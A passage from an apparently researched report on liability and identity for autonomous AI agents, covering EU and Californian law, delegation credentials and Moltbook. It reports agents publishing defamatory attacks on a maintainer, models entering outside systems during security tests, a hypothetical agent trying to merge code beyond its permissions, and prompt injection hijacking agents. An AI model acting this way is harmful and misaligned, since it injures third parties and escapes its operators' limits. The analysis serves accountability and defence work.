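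A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must take into account its ability to keep learning after sale, and the recitals state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. These rules are much tougher on manufacturers than the Californian statute is on defendants. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, but this will be hard to argue if researchers have already described the tendency in print.

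The Directive also makes cases easier to prove. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order disclosure of evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely, and doesn't have to explain the inner workings of a model.

Liability falls mainly on manufacturers, including companies that put their own brand on somebody else's product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. Distributors therefore have a financial reason to know who supplies them, while GitHub has no such reason to know who its users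 are. Victims have three years to bring a claim from when they know, or should know, whom to sue, but the right normally expires ten years after the product went on the market.

Someone who only runs an agent is not a manufacturer. A company that builds an agent for its own commercial use is a manufacturer, but a hobbyist who builds one at home is not, because the Directive covers only commercial activity. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer can publish agent software on a public repository without becoming liable. A company that builds the same code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or collects personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

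Under the European rules, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. The rules don't cover financial loss by itself, breaches of privacy or discrimination, though victims can still use other laws.

| What a defective agent does | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
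|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the freelancer uses them for work |
| Spends $5,000 of its user's money on unwanted goods | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Publishes a lie that costs someone a contract | No |
| Publishes a lie that causes a medically recognised illness | Perhaps |

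These omissions matter because agents mostly handle text, money and work files. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses, and that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear their agent's losses.

### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022. It covered claims based on fault, so it could have helped people suing an operator as well as those suing a manufacturer. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

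Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act mainly governs what companies must do before any harm occurs, and a victim seeking compensation needs a different kind of law. A claim against a careless operator still falls under each country's ordinary tort law.

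### A false attack on a named person

Suppose an agent's blog post falsely accuses Anna Keller, a volunteer maintainer in California, of taking bribes to reject code. One of her clients reads it and cancels a $30,000 contract. The agent's operator, who never read its posts, had told it to blog often. The agent runs on free software that volunteers wrote and uses a commercial company's model.

Keller's best claim is against the operator, for defamation. She doesn't need a prior relationship like Moffatt's, because everyone has a duty not to publish damaging falsehoods about other people. The operator may reply that the agent was the publisher. AB 316 bars the defence that the agent acted autonomously, but it doesn't make the agent's act the operator's. Keller would have to show that the operator opened the blog, told the agent to post and could have taken the post down. A court that regards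 the agent as a tool should find that sufficient.

Fault is harder to establish. The Assembly committee listed defamation among the claims that require intent, and asked how such claims would work when an AI is the source of the harm. The problem is smaller for private plaintiffs, who under American law usually have to prove only that the defendant was negligent about the truth. Letting an agent write about real people with nobody checking looks negligent, particularly since the matplotlib incident became widely known. Before February 2026, an operator could more plausibly have said that they did not foresee the harm.

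If Keller counts as a public figure, she must prove that the operator knew the accusation was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator who never read the accusation had no doubts about it, so this rule protects the people who supervise least. Keller could argue that letting an agent publish unsupervised was itself reckless, but courts have not settled whether that is enough. The law also generally protects opinion. Calling a maintainer a hypocrite who is guarding a fiefdom is probably opinion, so someone in Scott Shambaugh's position might have a claim only over the invented facts.

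An email from the client explaining the cancellation would help considerably to prove causation and damage. Without one, the operator could say that the client left for another reason.

The case against the volunteers who wrote the agent software is much weaker. Keller would have to persuade a court that they owed a duty to protect strangers' reputations, and that it was careless to release software that could publish without approval. They could answer that the operator chose to run it that way. AB 316 lets them present evidence of the operator's fault, and a jury might assign most of the blame to the operator. In Europe they would be exempt from the product liability rules as long as they supplied the software non-commercially.

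The model provider has money but is further from the publication. The closest case is *Starbuck v. Google*, in which the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the claims proceed in July. She wrote of "a new frontier for defamation law" but applied ordinary precedents at this early stage, and has not ruled on whether Google is liable.

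Google ran that chatbot and delivered its answers. Keller's provider only returned text to the operator's software, which then posted it. The provider could say it had no way of knowing whether the text was a blog post, fiction or a private note. It could also deny that its model wrote the accusation. The operator in the matplotlib case switched between several companies' models, and a victim in such a case might need records from all of them to find the right defendant.

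A provider might try to rely on a 1996 US statute that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. That protection is weaker if the service helped create the content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes *Bouck*, in which a court let claims go ahead on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The ruling came before any findings of fact and doesn't bind other courts.

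Keller could instead sue over the model's design. Plaintiffs have done this over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) describes a 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* as a turning point for such claims. But those cases involve deaths, and courts have traditionally been much less willing to apply product liability law to lost business.

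The European Directive has the same limit. If Keller lived in France, it would not cover her lost contract. If the attack caused her medically recognised depression, she could try to claim for that and the resulting loss of income. The manufacturer would point to a recital under which information is not a product, and argue that the words, not the software, harmed her. She would answer that the agent is software and that publishing invented crimes is a defect in it. Either reading seems possible, and the new rules have no case law yet.

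### Companies that named themselves

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents that year in which the company's models entered outside systems during security tests. Stanciuc reports that over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

The operator was already known in these cases. A single company had both trained and run the model, so it could not blame a separate developer, and it could afford to pay. Regulators could also act without waiting for a victim to sue. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible violations of consumer law. The European Commission is also investigating both companies.

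The Product Liability Directive would have done little for the organisations affected, since only individuals can claim under it. It may also not cover a model that a company is still testing, which might not count as being on the market. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that includes testing and development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Neither idea would cover a private individual running somebody else's agent.

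Heavier liability could also make companies slower to disclose. Outsiders may never learn about an intrusion that did no visible damage, so whether they find out depends partly on the company's honesty. Regulators can preserve the incentive to disclose by treating concealment as a much more serious offence than the accident, but they first have to discover the concealment.

### Insurance and deposits

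If Keller wins $30,000 from an operator who has $1,000, she collects at most $1,000. Neither AB 316 nor the Directive requires anyone to carry insurance. The Directive does allow member states to set up compensation schemes for when the liable companies are insolvent, preferably without public money. Like the public funds for victims of car accidents, such a scheme would not deter anyone.

Compulsory insurance would not necessarily lead to more supervision. Suppose an agent causes an average of $150 of harm a month without review and $30 with it, and review costs $400 a month. An insurer that could tell whether the agent's work was reviewed would charge about $120 a month more if it wasn't. The operator would pay the higher premium and keep skipping review, though victims would still be compensated. Insurance encourages supervision only when review reduces expected harm by more than it costs,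 which is arguably how it should work.

Insurers have few past claims on which to base prices, and an agent's risk can change whenever its operator switches to another model. They also find it hard to observe how operators supervise their agents. An agent's logs could show that the operator approved each post before publication, but not whether the operator read it, so a discount for approvals might lead operators to approve posts quickly without reading them.

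A deposit is simpler. A platform could require $4,000 for each agent's account, keep the money if it upholds a serious complaint, and otherwise return it when the account closes. If an unreviewed agent has more than a 10% chance each month of losing the deposit, review becomes worth its cost. Someone with a hundred agents would have to pay a hundred deposits. Unlike any liability rule, a deposit works both when the operator is anonymous and when the operator couldn't pay damages.

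But a $4,000 deposit would exclude most hobbyists and students, including careful ones. A $500 deposit would have the same deterrent effect only if the chance of losing it exceeded 80%. Platforms would have a financial interest in the cases they judged unless forfeited deposits went elsewhere. People could also file malicious complaints against agents they disliked. The operators who most need watching could avoid the deposit by passing their agents off as people or publishing from their own servers.

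Deposits and insurance fit better where an agent's operator already has to register. Claims Journal mentions a plan by Delaware officials for a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to autonomously run firms. A victim could then sue the firm itself, but the firm might own nothing. The state could refuse to register an uninsured firm, as it can with an uninsured car.

### Whose choices the rules change

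AB 316 affects only the chance of a sanction once the operator has been identified. In the earlier made-up case, that chance was 20%, and supervision was worthwhile for the operator if the chance of identification was above 10%. Suppose the statute raises the 20% to 25%, a generous assumption because nobody had won with the argument it removes. The threshold then falls from 10% to 8%. This doesn't change the behaviour of an operator with a 5% chance of being identified, who still skips review, or one with a 50% chance, who was already reviewing.

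Even those figures apply only if victims sue. Keller might have to spend $50,000 on lawyers to recover $30,000, and many people would give up. AB 316 makes her case slightly cheaper to bring, which may be its most useful effect, but most victims of an unsupervised agent will have lost far less than she did.

The Directive makes commercial manufacturers liable, not ordinary operators. Manufacturers are easy to find, can usually pay and decide what an agent does by default. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers, and each year its agent wrongly deletes €5,000 worth of personal data for one in 10,000 of them. The company can expect to pay €50,000 a year. If a screen asking for approval before each deletion would prevent half of that and cost €20,000 a year, adding it would save the company €5,000 a year. The company cannot avoid paying by putting a disclaimer in its terms, because the Directive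 forbids manufacturers to limit their liability to victims by contract.

That could reduce unsupervised deployment among people who keep the default settings because they never thought about the risk. An operator who finds the approval screen annoying can still switch to free software without one. If volunteers supply that software outside commerce, they are not liable under the Directive when it deletes the wrong files.

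## Delegation credentials: agents that carry proof of who sent them

Liability rules do little for a victim who cannot find the operator. Several groups of researchers therefore want agents to carry the operator's details. A delegation credential is a signed digital record that a named party has authorised an agent to do certain things for a certain time. The agent shows it to a website or other service, which can check it before letting the agent act.

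### Identifying an agent

Chan and colleagues propose three ways of tying information to an agent: identity binding, certification and agent IDs.

Identity binding links an agent to a verified person or company, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. Many services already do part of this by making users log in, but a login may lead only to a pseudonym. The link can also break if the operator's name is a label attached to the agent's output, because anyone who copies the output can remove the label.

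Certification attaches claims to an agent, such as which tools it can use, how it handles confidential data and how much it may do without approval. Browsers use similar certificates to confirm who controls a website's address. A certificate saying that somebody regularly reviews the agent's actions would come closest to evidence of supervision, but the certifier would have to verify it. Certifiers have failed at easier tasks. TrustARC often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them, and Chan and colleagues cite 2009 research suggesting that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than others.

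An agent ID uniquely identifies one running copy of an agent, and the certificates and the operator's identity can be attached to it. Thousands of people may run the same software on the same model, so the product's name doesn't show whose agent did something. If an agent splits a job among helpers, an ID could also link the helpers' actions to the agent that created them. But attackers can steal IDs, and leaked records of an agent's activity could show which operators are worth targeting.

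### From logging in to delegating

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on two systems that most internet users have used unknowingly. One of them, OAuth 2.0, lets a person give one service limited access to their account on another without sharing their password. Suppose you want an online calendar to read your flight times from an airline. You log in to the airline and agree, and the calendar receives a token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. The token might let it read your itinerary but not book a flight. It keeps working while you are offline, which was one of the main purposes of the design.

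OAuth deals with permission. OpenID Connect adds identity, which lets people use a Google account to log in elsewhere. A company called an OpenID provider checks the login and issues an ID token with information about the user. The provider signs the token with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, a check that fails if even one character of the token has changed.

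South and colleagues keep the ID token and add two more credentials:

| Credential | What it contains | Where it comes from | What the service checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about the person | The OpenID provider signs it | The provider's signature |
| Agent-ID token | A unique identifier and perhaps the agent's abilities, limits and links to other systems | The user registers the agent with the provider and controls its keys | That the agent matches its registration |
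| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the permitted actions and an expiry time, perhaps with addresses for revocation and logging | The user signs it | The user's signature, the references, the scope, the time and whether the user has revoked it |

The person's identity can be based on an email account, a company account or something stronger, such as a government-backed digital identity. If it is based on a free email account, a valid chain of credentials leads only to that account. The matplotlib agent's operator could have set up such a chain and stayed anonymous.

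South and colleagues want the permissions in a structured form that ordinary software can enforce. They don't trust plain English alone, because a model may misread it or an attacker may persuade the model to ignore it. A user could still write an instruction in plain English, have a language model translate it into precise rules, and approve the result. But structured rules are much better for listing resources, such as folders or repositories, than for describing open-ended tasks such as "only fix bugs worth fixing", which is hard to turn into a rule that a server can check.

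### One agent, one repository, one week

Suppose a programmer named Ruth wants her agent to open pull requests in a single repository, chartlib, for a week. The site that hosts chartlib accepts delegation credentials.

On Monday morning, Ruth logs in to her OpenID provider, which has already checked her passport. The provider issues her an ID token, and she registers her agent. A model turns her instruction into a rule that lets the agent open pull requests in chartlib, and do nothing else, until 9am the following Monday. Ruth reads the rule and signs a delegation token containing it.

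That night the agent fixes a bug and sends a pull request with all three credentials. The site makes these checks:

1. It uses the provider's public key to confirm that the provider issued Ruth's ID token.
2. It confirms the agent's registration and asks the agent to sign a fresh message with its own key. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe safeguards of this kind, which make a stolen token useless to a thief who doesn't have the key.
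3. It checks Ruth's signature on the delegation token and confirms that the token refers to this user and this agent.
4. It confirms that the rule covers pull requests in chartlib, that the week isn't over, and that Ruth hasn't revoked the token.

Everything matches, so the site opens the pull request and records whose agent sent it.

By Wednesday no maintainer has looked at the fix, and the agent tries to merge it into chartlib itself. The signatures are still valid, but the rule doesn't list merging, so the site refuses and logs the attempt. The limit would hold even if an attacker had tricked the agent, because the site, not the model, enforces it. But a site that checked the signatures and ignored the rule would have allowed the merge.

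Ruth sees the log on Thursday and revokes the token, and the agent's next request fails. If the site checked only the token's expiry time, the agent could keep making requests until Monday. Otsuka and colleagues describe a protocol that prevents this by alerting services as soon as a provider withdraws access.

None of this would have stopped the agent from opening 60 worthless pull requests in chartlib on Tuesday, because Ruth had allowed it to open pull requests there. She could have limited it to five, but the site still couldn't have checked whether those five were any good.

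The credential would also matter in a legal dispute. South and colleagues compare it to the security procedures that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act encourages parties to agree on. A court could use Ruth's signature as evidence that the agent was hers. The credential might also protect her, because it shows the other side what the agent may do. In the earlier example, the supplier had no way of knowing that the manufacturer's agent was not allowed to pay more than $10 a sensor. A supplier who had received a credential stating that limit could hardly claim not to have known about it.

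### A second and a third agent

Suppose Ruth's agent asks a testing company's agent to check its work. The testing agent passes part of the job to a freelancer's agent, which opens a pull request adding tests to chartlib.

Ruth's agent could hand its tokens to the freelancer's agent. The site would then attribute the pull request to Ruth's agent, or reject it because the freelancer's agent lacked the right key. It would be better to issue a new token that names the user and the acting agent separately, as the OpenID Foundation has proposed. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth and its extensions handle a single delegation well, such as the one from Ruth to her own agent.

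The problem arises in the later handovers. Ruth's agent instructed the testing agent, which then instructed the freelancer's agent. The site may be able to confirm whose agent is contacting it, but it has no standard way to verify the agent's claim to be working for Ruth. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed protocol can prove which human authorised a particular action "at the third or fourth hop" of such a chain.

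The first reason they give is that no widely used token records the whole chain in a form that outsiders can verify. The second is that services lack a common vocabulary for permissions. Each handover should narrow, or at least not widen, what the next agent may do. But if chartlib's site has a permission called "open pull request" and the testing company has one called "repository write", a computer can't tell whether the second is wider than the first. The records are also hard to piece together, because no standard ensures that three organisations' logs can be matched.

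South and colleagues suggest that an agent receiving a job should restate its permissions in structured form, which the first agent or the user would then approve and log. This would catch honest misunderstandings, but it wouldn't give chartlib's site independent proof, and an approval from Ruth's agent wouldn't mean that Ruth knew about the freelancer.

Even if the maintainers lose track of Ruth, they can ask the freelancer about the tests, provided the freelancer's agent carries the freelancer's own credential. Linus Torvalds was content with something similar in 2004, when he wanted each person in a patch's history to know the next one along. But those people were supposed to know what they were passing on. The freelancer may have been asleep at the time and could reasonably say that the job came from the testing company, which could say that it came from Ruth.

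### What the standards cover and what newer designs add

Otsuka and colleagues drew on about 80 sources and rated ten protocols, specifications, regulations and guidelines. They judged only one ready for use, a system that gives each running program a short-lived identity. This system proves which program is calling but doesn't cover what the program may do. They rated OAuth 2.0 as partial because it can't handle delegation chains. A draft meant to combine existing standards for agents still had "TODO Security" in place of its security discussion.

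Many organisations don't use the tools that already exist. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared keys. When ten agents share one key, even their owner may struggle to tell which one deleted a file.

Researchers have since proposed several ways to handle chains. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey from November, describes signed credentials that tie an agent's authority to one particular request, and tokens that an agent can restrict but not widen before passing them on. With such a token, the freelancer's agent could not have gained permission to merge unless Ruth's agent already had it. Another design, VERA, records who has authorised whom. If Ruth and a colleague have both authorised the testing agent and Ruth withdraws her authorisation, the agent keeps the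 access it has through the colleague. These designs need every service involved to verify the tokens and keep up with revocations, so a single site can't solve the problem on its own.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that holding a key doesn't prove who is at the computer or what software is running. The operator registers the agent and digital fingerprints of its code and settings on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter. The operator's device checks their face before it signs a credential listing the operator, the agent, the task, the permissions and the period of validity. The agent then produces a mathematical proof that the registered code ran and that the face matched, without revealing the face.

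Lin and colleagues built and tested a prototype on an ordinary Apple computer. Proving the face match took 15 seconds, checking the settings took 31, and each of three turns of the agent's work took 38 to 40, for a total of about 2 minutes 42 seconds. Anyone receiving the proof could verify it in less than a tenth of a second. At that proving speed, an agent that takes 500 turns to fix a bug would need more than five hours of proving, which might be acceptable for a large payment but not for a pull request. Registering users and agents also incurs blockchain fees.

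The face check is weaker evidence of supervision than it sounds. The prototype checked the face once and then ran three turns of work, so the operator could have left after the first 15 seconds. The proof also shows only that two descriptions of a face match, so someone who controls the computer might be able to supply the stored description twice without going near the camera.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a system in which the owner signs a delegation credential with a start and end time. The system records ownership so that the owner cannot later deny it. It also compares measurements of the agent's behavior, such as response time, with what the owner registered, to catch someone secretly swapping the model. Many swaps would escape notice, because a replacement that behaves much like the original stays within the permitted range.

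The paper's most useful contribution here may be its treatment of revocation, which can arrive too late. In its worked example, Alice's trading agent has submitted a $50,000 trade when she decides to stop it. Large trades have to wait about 13 minutes before they execute, and a revocation takes about 4 minutes to become final. Alice sends hers one minute after the trade is submitted, so it takes effect with about 8 minutes to spare. If she had waited 10 minutes, it would have been too late. A code-hosting site could copy this idea without a blockchain by holding an agent's contributions for an hour before anyone sees them, so that an operator who notices a problem in that time can withdraw them.

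Ramil and colleagues prove theorems about their design but do not test an implementation. The design covers only delegation from a person to an agent, so it does not fill the gap in longer chains. They acknowledge that it solves attribution but not enforcement. If the owner uses a pseudonym, the system can show which pseudonym is liable, but it can't make anyone pay more than they have already put up as security.

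### NIST's project and the agents it leaves out

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the subject in February 2026. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) asked the public to comment by 2 April on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, how to stop anyone from later denying an agent's actions, and how to limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

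The project is mainly for companies that use agents themselves. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026) describes a demonstration in "enterprise settings" that uses commercial products and leads to a practical guide. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains the premise that a company's identity system should recognise each agent, instead of letting agents run anonymously on shared credentials.

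NIST has since published a summary of the comments. In a post that draws on them, NIST argues that many of the problems are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades." Shared keys are one example. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". In November the page still listed the project as soliciting comments on a rolling basis. NIST had not yet decided whether a demonstration was the best approach.

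A company knows its employees and can issue an agent's credential, read the agent's logs and discipline whoever set it up. The maintainers of matplotlib could do none of this with a stranger's agent. A guide written for companies might still help them indirectly, if software makers build the same features into products that private individuals use. *Re: Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a public comment on the concept paper, asked NIST to widen the project to include agents on open networks and decentralised identifiers, which don't depend on a single company or employer.

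More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the consensus from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. It includes ten principles for managing agents. One of these, "traceable identity", is that people should be able to establish which agent did what, for whom and with what permission. An agent's credentials should cover specific actions and expire, and the agent should not be able to transfer them. Organisations should also decide what happens to a credential when an agent keeps running after the user who authorised it has logged off, as unsupervised agents normally do.

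Companies have begun to build parts of a delegation credential. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that a site can confirm they came from that product, but the signature alone doesn't identify which OpenAI customer sent the agent. China's internet regulator has called for a central register where people could look up an agent's developer and capabilities. That would help with a defective product, but the developer's name is not much use against a careless operator who downloaded the software.

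### Permission is not supervision

A delegation credential shows what Ruth allowed her agent to do, but not that she read any of its pull requests, and it works equally well while she is on holiday. OAuth tokens let software act while a person is away, so a system built on them makes unsupervised deployment easier as well as more traceable.

A project could also require Ruth to approve each pull request on her phone and sign the approval with her own key. The OpenID Foundation already has a method for sending such requests to a user's device. A signed approval is close to an attestation, and Ruth would find it harder to deny responsibility for a pull request she had personally approved. But South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", where users who receive too many requests grant them without looking. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to stop asking, would probably have approved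 every request.

The credential may also point to a person who did nothing wrong. An attacker who hides instructions in a bug report might take control of Ruth's agent, and every signature would still be valid. Otsuka and colleagues note that the identity system cannot detect this. Ruth would then have to explain actions that neither she nor her agent's normal instructions had called for. Narrow permissions limit the damage an attacker can do in her name, so a careful operator has her own reason to use them.

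Delegation credentials can also reduce privacy, because an OpenID provider that handles every login can see which services a person's agents visit. South and colleagues suggest using a different pseudonym for each service, or credentials that the user holds and shows without involving the provider each time. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment, and conclude that identity binding won't suit every use of agents.

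### Refusing agents that have no credential

South and colleagues' design doesn't require anyone to take part, so the operators who cause the most trouble can leave the credential out. They can run free agent software on a home computer and have it use an ordinary account, a password and a web browser.

Services can turn away agents that don't have credentials. This works well if a service deals only with agents or requires them to use a separate entry point. But a site like GitHub also serves people and ordinary programs, which don't have agent IDs, so it can't reject everyone without one. GitHub's rules already require a human to take responsibility for a machine account, but an operator can evade them by pretending that the account belongs to a person. Chan and colleagues say that the puzzles websites use to keep out bots are unreliable. An agent can also work slowly enough to pass for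 a human.

They suggest making the honest route more attractive by giving agents a separate channel that is faster, has higher limits and requires an ID. They warned in 2025 that this might be urgent, because agents then found human websites difficult and would have less reason to use a special channel once those sites became easy for them. Today's agents are much more capable, so higher limits are probably a better inducement than convenience. Higher limits would appeal to a business that makes thousands of requests an hour, but offer little to someone whose agent sends three pull requests a night. Maintainers who already have too many pull requests may not want to raise the limits at all.

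Refusing agents without credentials also has side effects. Otsuka and colleagues argue that when companies block these agents, employees move them to channels that nobody monitors. They add that large companies have the resources to manage credentials properly but hobbyists and small open-source projects often don't, so a strict rule may select for resources more than for trustworthiness. They suggest strong checks only where the risk is high. A code-hosting site might let any agent report a bug but require a credential before an agent contacts a hundred projects. That seems a sensible compromise, although it wouldn't stop an attack like the one on Scott Shambaugh, which requires only a blog.

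### What a credential changes for the operator

In the earlier made-up case, a month's review costs $400, and an operator who is identified has a 20% chance of losing $20,000. Suppose the operator also gains $600 a month from the agent's contributions and, without a credential, has a 5% chance of being identified. The expected sanction is then $200, so the operator nets $400 by skipping review, compared with $200 by reviewing.

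Suppose the agent carries a credential that rests on a verified name, and the chance of identification rises to 90%. The expected sanction for skipping review becomes $3,600, so the operator reviews. But the operator can choose whether to carry the credential, and leaving it out is still worth $400. To change that, a service has to catch disguised agents. If it only turns away the agents it catches, so that their operators gain nothing and risk no sanction, it must catch more than half of them before reviewing becomes the better choice. A service that catches one in ten would inconvenience honest operators without changing what the others do.

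People who never thought about the risk may be easier to reach, because they tend to keep the default settings. South and colleagues point out that a company selling an agent could register it with an identity provider in the background when the customer creates it. The customer would then be traceable without having chosen to be, but this could affect how they supervised the agent only once they knew about it.

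If an operator has only $1,000 to lose, the expected sanction is just $180 even at a 90% chance of identification. Skipping review is then worth $420 a month, compared with $200 for reviewing. But a verified name also lets a service ban the person instead of the account. If the operator would otherwise have kept reviewing and gaining $200 a month, a one-year ban costs them $2,400. A 10% monthly chance of that ban reduces the value of skipping review by $240, to $180, which is slightly less than reviewing is worth. The ban has this effect only if the operator can't obtain a second credential under another name.

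## Proving that a person stands behind an agent: Moltbook, personhood credentials and payments

A delegation credential works only if the operator chooses to carry it and the website chooses to check it. Open platforms have other ways of tying an agent to a person. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, asks owners to claim their agents publicly. A personhood credential proves that a real person is involved without revealing who. Payment schemes rely on the bank account or card behind a purchase.

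### Claiming an agent

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only agents were supposed to post. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent registers with a single request to the site's server, and a human then verifies it by email and with a post on X. The agent's profile displays the owner's X name.

The claim shows that whoever set up the agent also controls an X account. This is useful if the account has ten years of posts and a known person behind it, but a new account may lead only to a throwaway email address. Scott Shambaugh asked for similar proof when he told people who said they ran the agent MJ Rathbun to post a key from one of its accounts.

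*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, reports that Moltbook's database listed 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz's researchers were browsing the site as ordinary users when they found a key to the whole database in the code sent to visitors' browsers. The site didn't limit registrations, so a short program could create millions of agents. It also had no way of checking whether an "agent" was an AI, and people could post as one by sending the server a simple request.

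That average is a poor guide to the typical owner, because a few people running such a program could account for most of the 1.5 million. Many of the agents also never posted. A separate study found 55,932 that posted or commented in the first two weeks, roughly three for every owner Wiz counted. Those owners were accounts rather than verified people, so there may have been fewer than 17,000 humans.

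The leak also undermined the ownership claims. The database contained every agent's secret key, which let anyone post as that agent, and until 1 February outsiders could edit existing posts. An owner whose agent had defamed somebody that week could plausibly have blamed a stranger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* says that weak verification and leaked keys together made large-scale impersonation possible. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and replaced all the keys.

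### What the 54% measures

For *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) collected 226,938 posts and measured how regularly each agent posted. OpenClaw wakes its agents on a timer, so Li expected an agent left alone to post at fairly even intervals and an owner's intervention to disturb the pattern. Shambaugh cited a Tsinghua University estimate, based on this study, that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, but the study doesn't show this.

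Li measured the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Four gaps of four hours give a score of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a score of about 1.3. Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were in between.

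The 54.8% is therefore a share of agents, not of activity, and it excludes the 82% of agents that had posted fewer than five times. An agent counts as human-influenced if its owner told it to post something, which is different from a human posing as a bot. Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, so the method's error rate is unknown.

The error rate may well be high. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest agents still active in March posted irregularly, but with typical gaps of under four minutes, and often under one. Software that works in bursts can evidently look irregular too. Moltbook also changed its instructions on 5 February, during Li's study, telling agents to check the site every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. An agent that posted at every check, with ten gaps of four hours followed by forty of half an hour, would score about 1.2 and count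 as human-influenced, even if its owner had never intervened.

Li relied mainly on the 44-hour shutdown to validate the method. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents posting were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, which Li took as a sign that human-operated agents returned first. But elsewhere Li attributes a rise in regular posting after the restart to unattended agents resuming before the humans did. These explanations conflict, and the 36.9% is hard to reconcile with the 54.8%. The study doesn't help determine whether a person wrote the attack on Shambaugh.

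Its evidence of coordinated accounts is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li first collected, almost all of them on a single day. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person controlled all four, although their comments varied more than single control would suggest.

### Moltbook's new rules

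On 8 February, Moltbook limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. But the limit applied to each agent separately, so an owner could get around it by registering more agents.

Later that month the site began to set puzzles that an AI can solve faster than a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues date the change to 25 February. In the week after it, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook loosened its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzles may not have caused the increase, but they didn't stop the spam. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people bypassed the site's agent verification to run spam campaigns. The site's checks also wrongly rejected at least one account that was almost certainly automated. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), Moltbook briefly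 suspended eudaemon_0 for failing an AI-verification test, although the account had averaged a comment every two and a half minutes over eleven days.

Even a puzzle that reliably showed no human was typing would do little for accountability, because a victim needs to know which human is responsible.

Meta bought Moltbook in March (Fortune, 2026). In an internal post quoted by TechRound, Meta executive Vishal Shah described the site as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". A few days after the purchase, new terms made users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today. By early June the site listed 206,839 human-verified agents out of 2,895,874 registered (about 7%).

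Making owners responsible seems fair because, as *When Agents Talk* points out, they write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Agents can still post while their owners are asleep, so Cobus Greyling, of the software company Kore.ai, goes too far when he says that nothing on the site happens "without explicit human direction", a remark quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026). The new terms resemble GitHub's rule on machine accounts and have the same weakness, because someone still has to find the responsible owner.

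### A real person without a name

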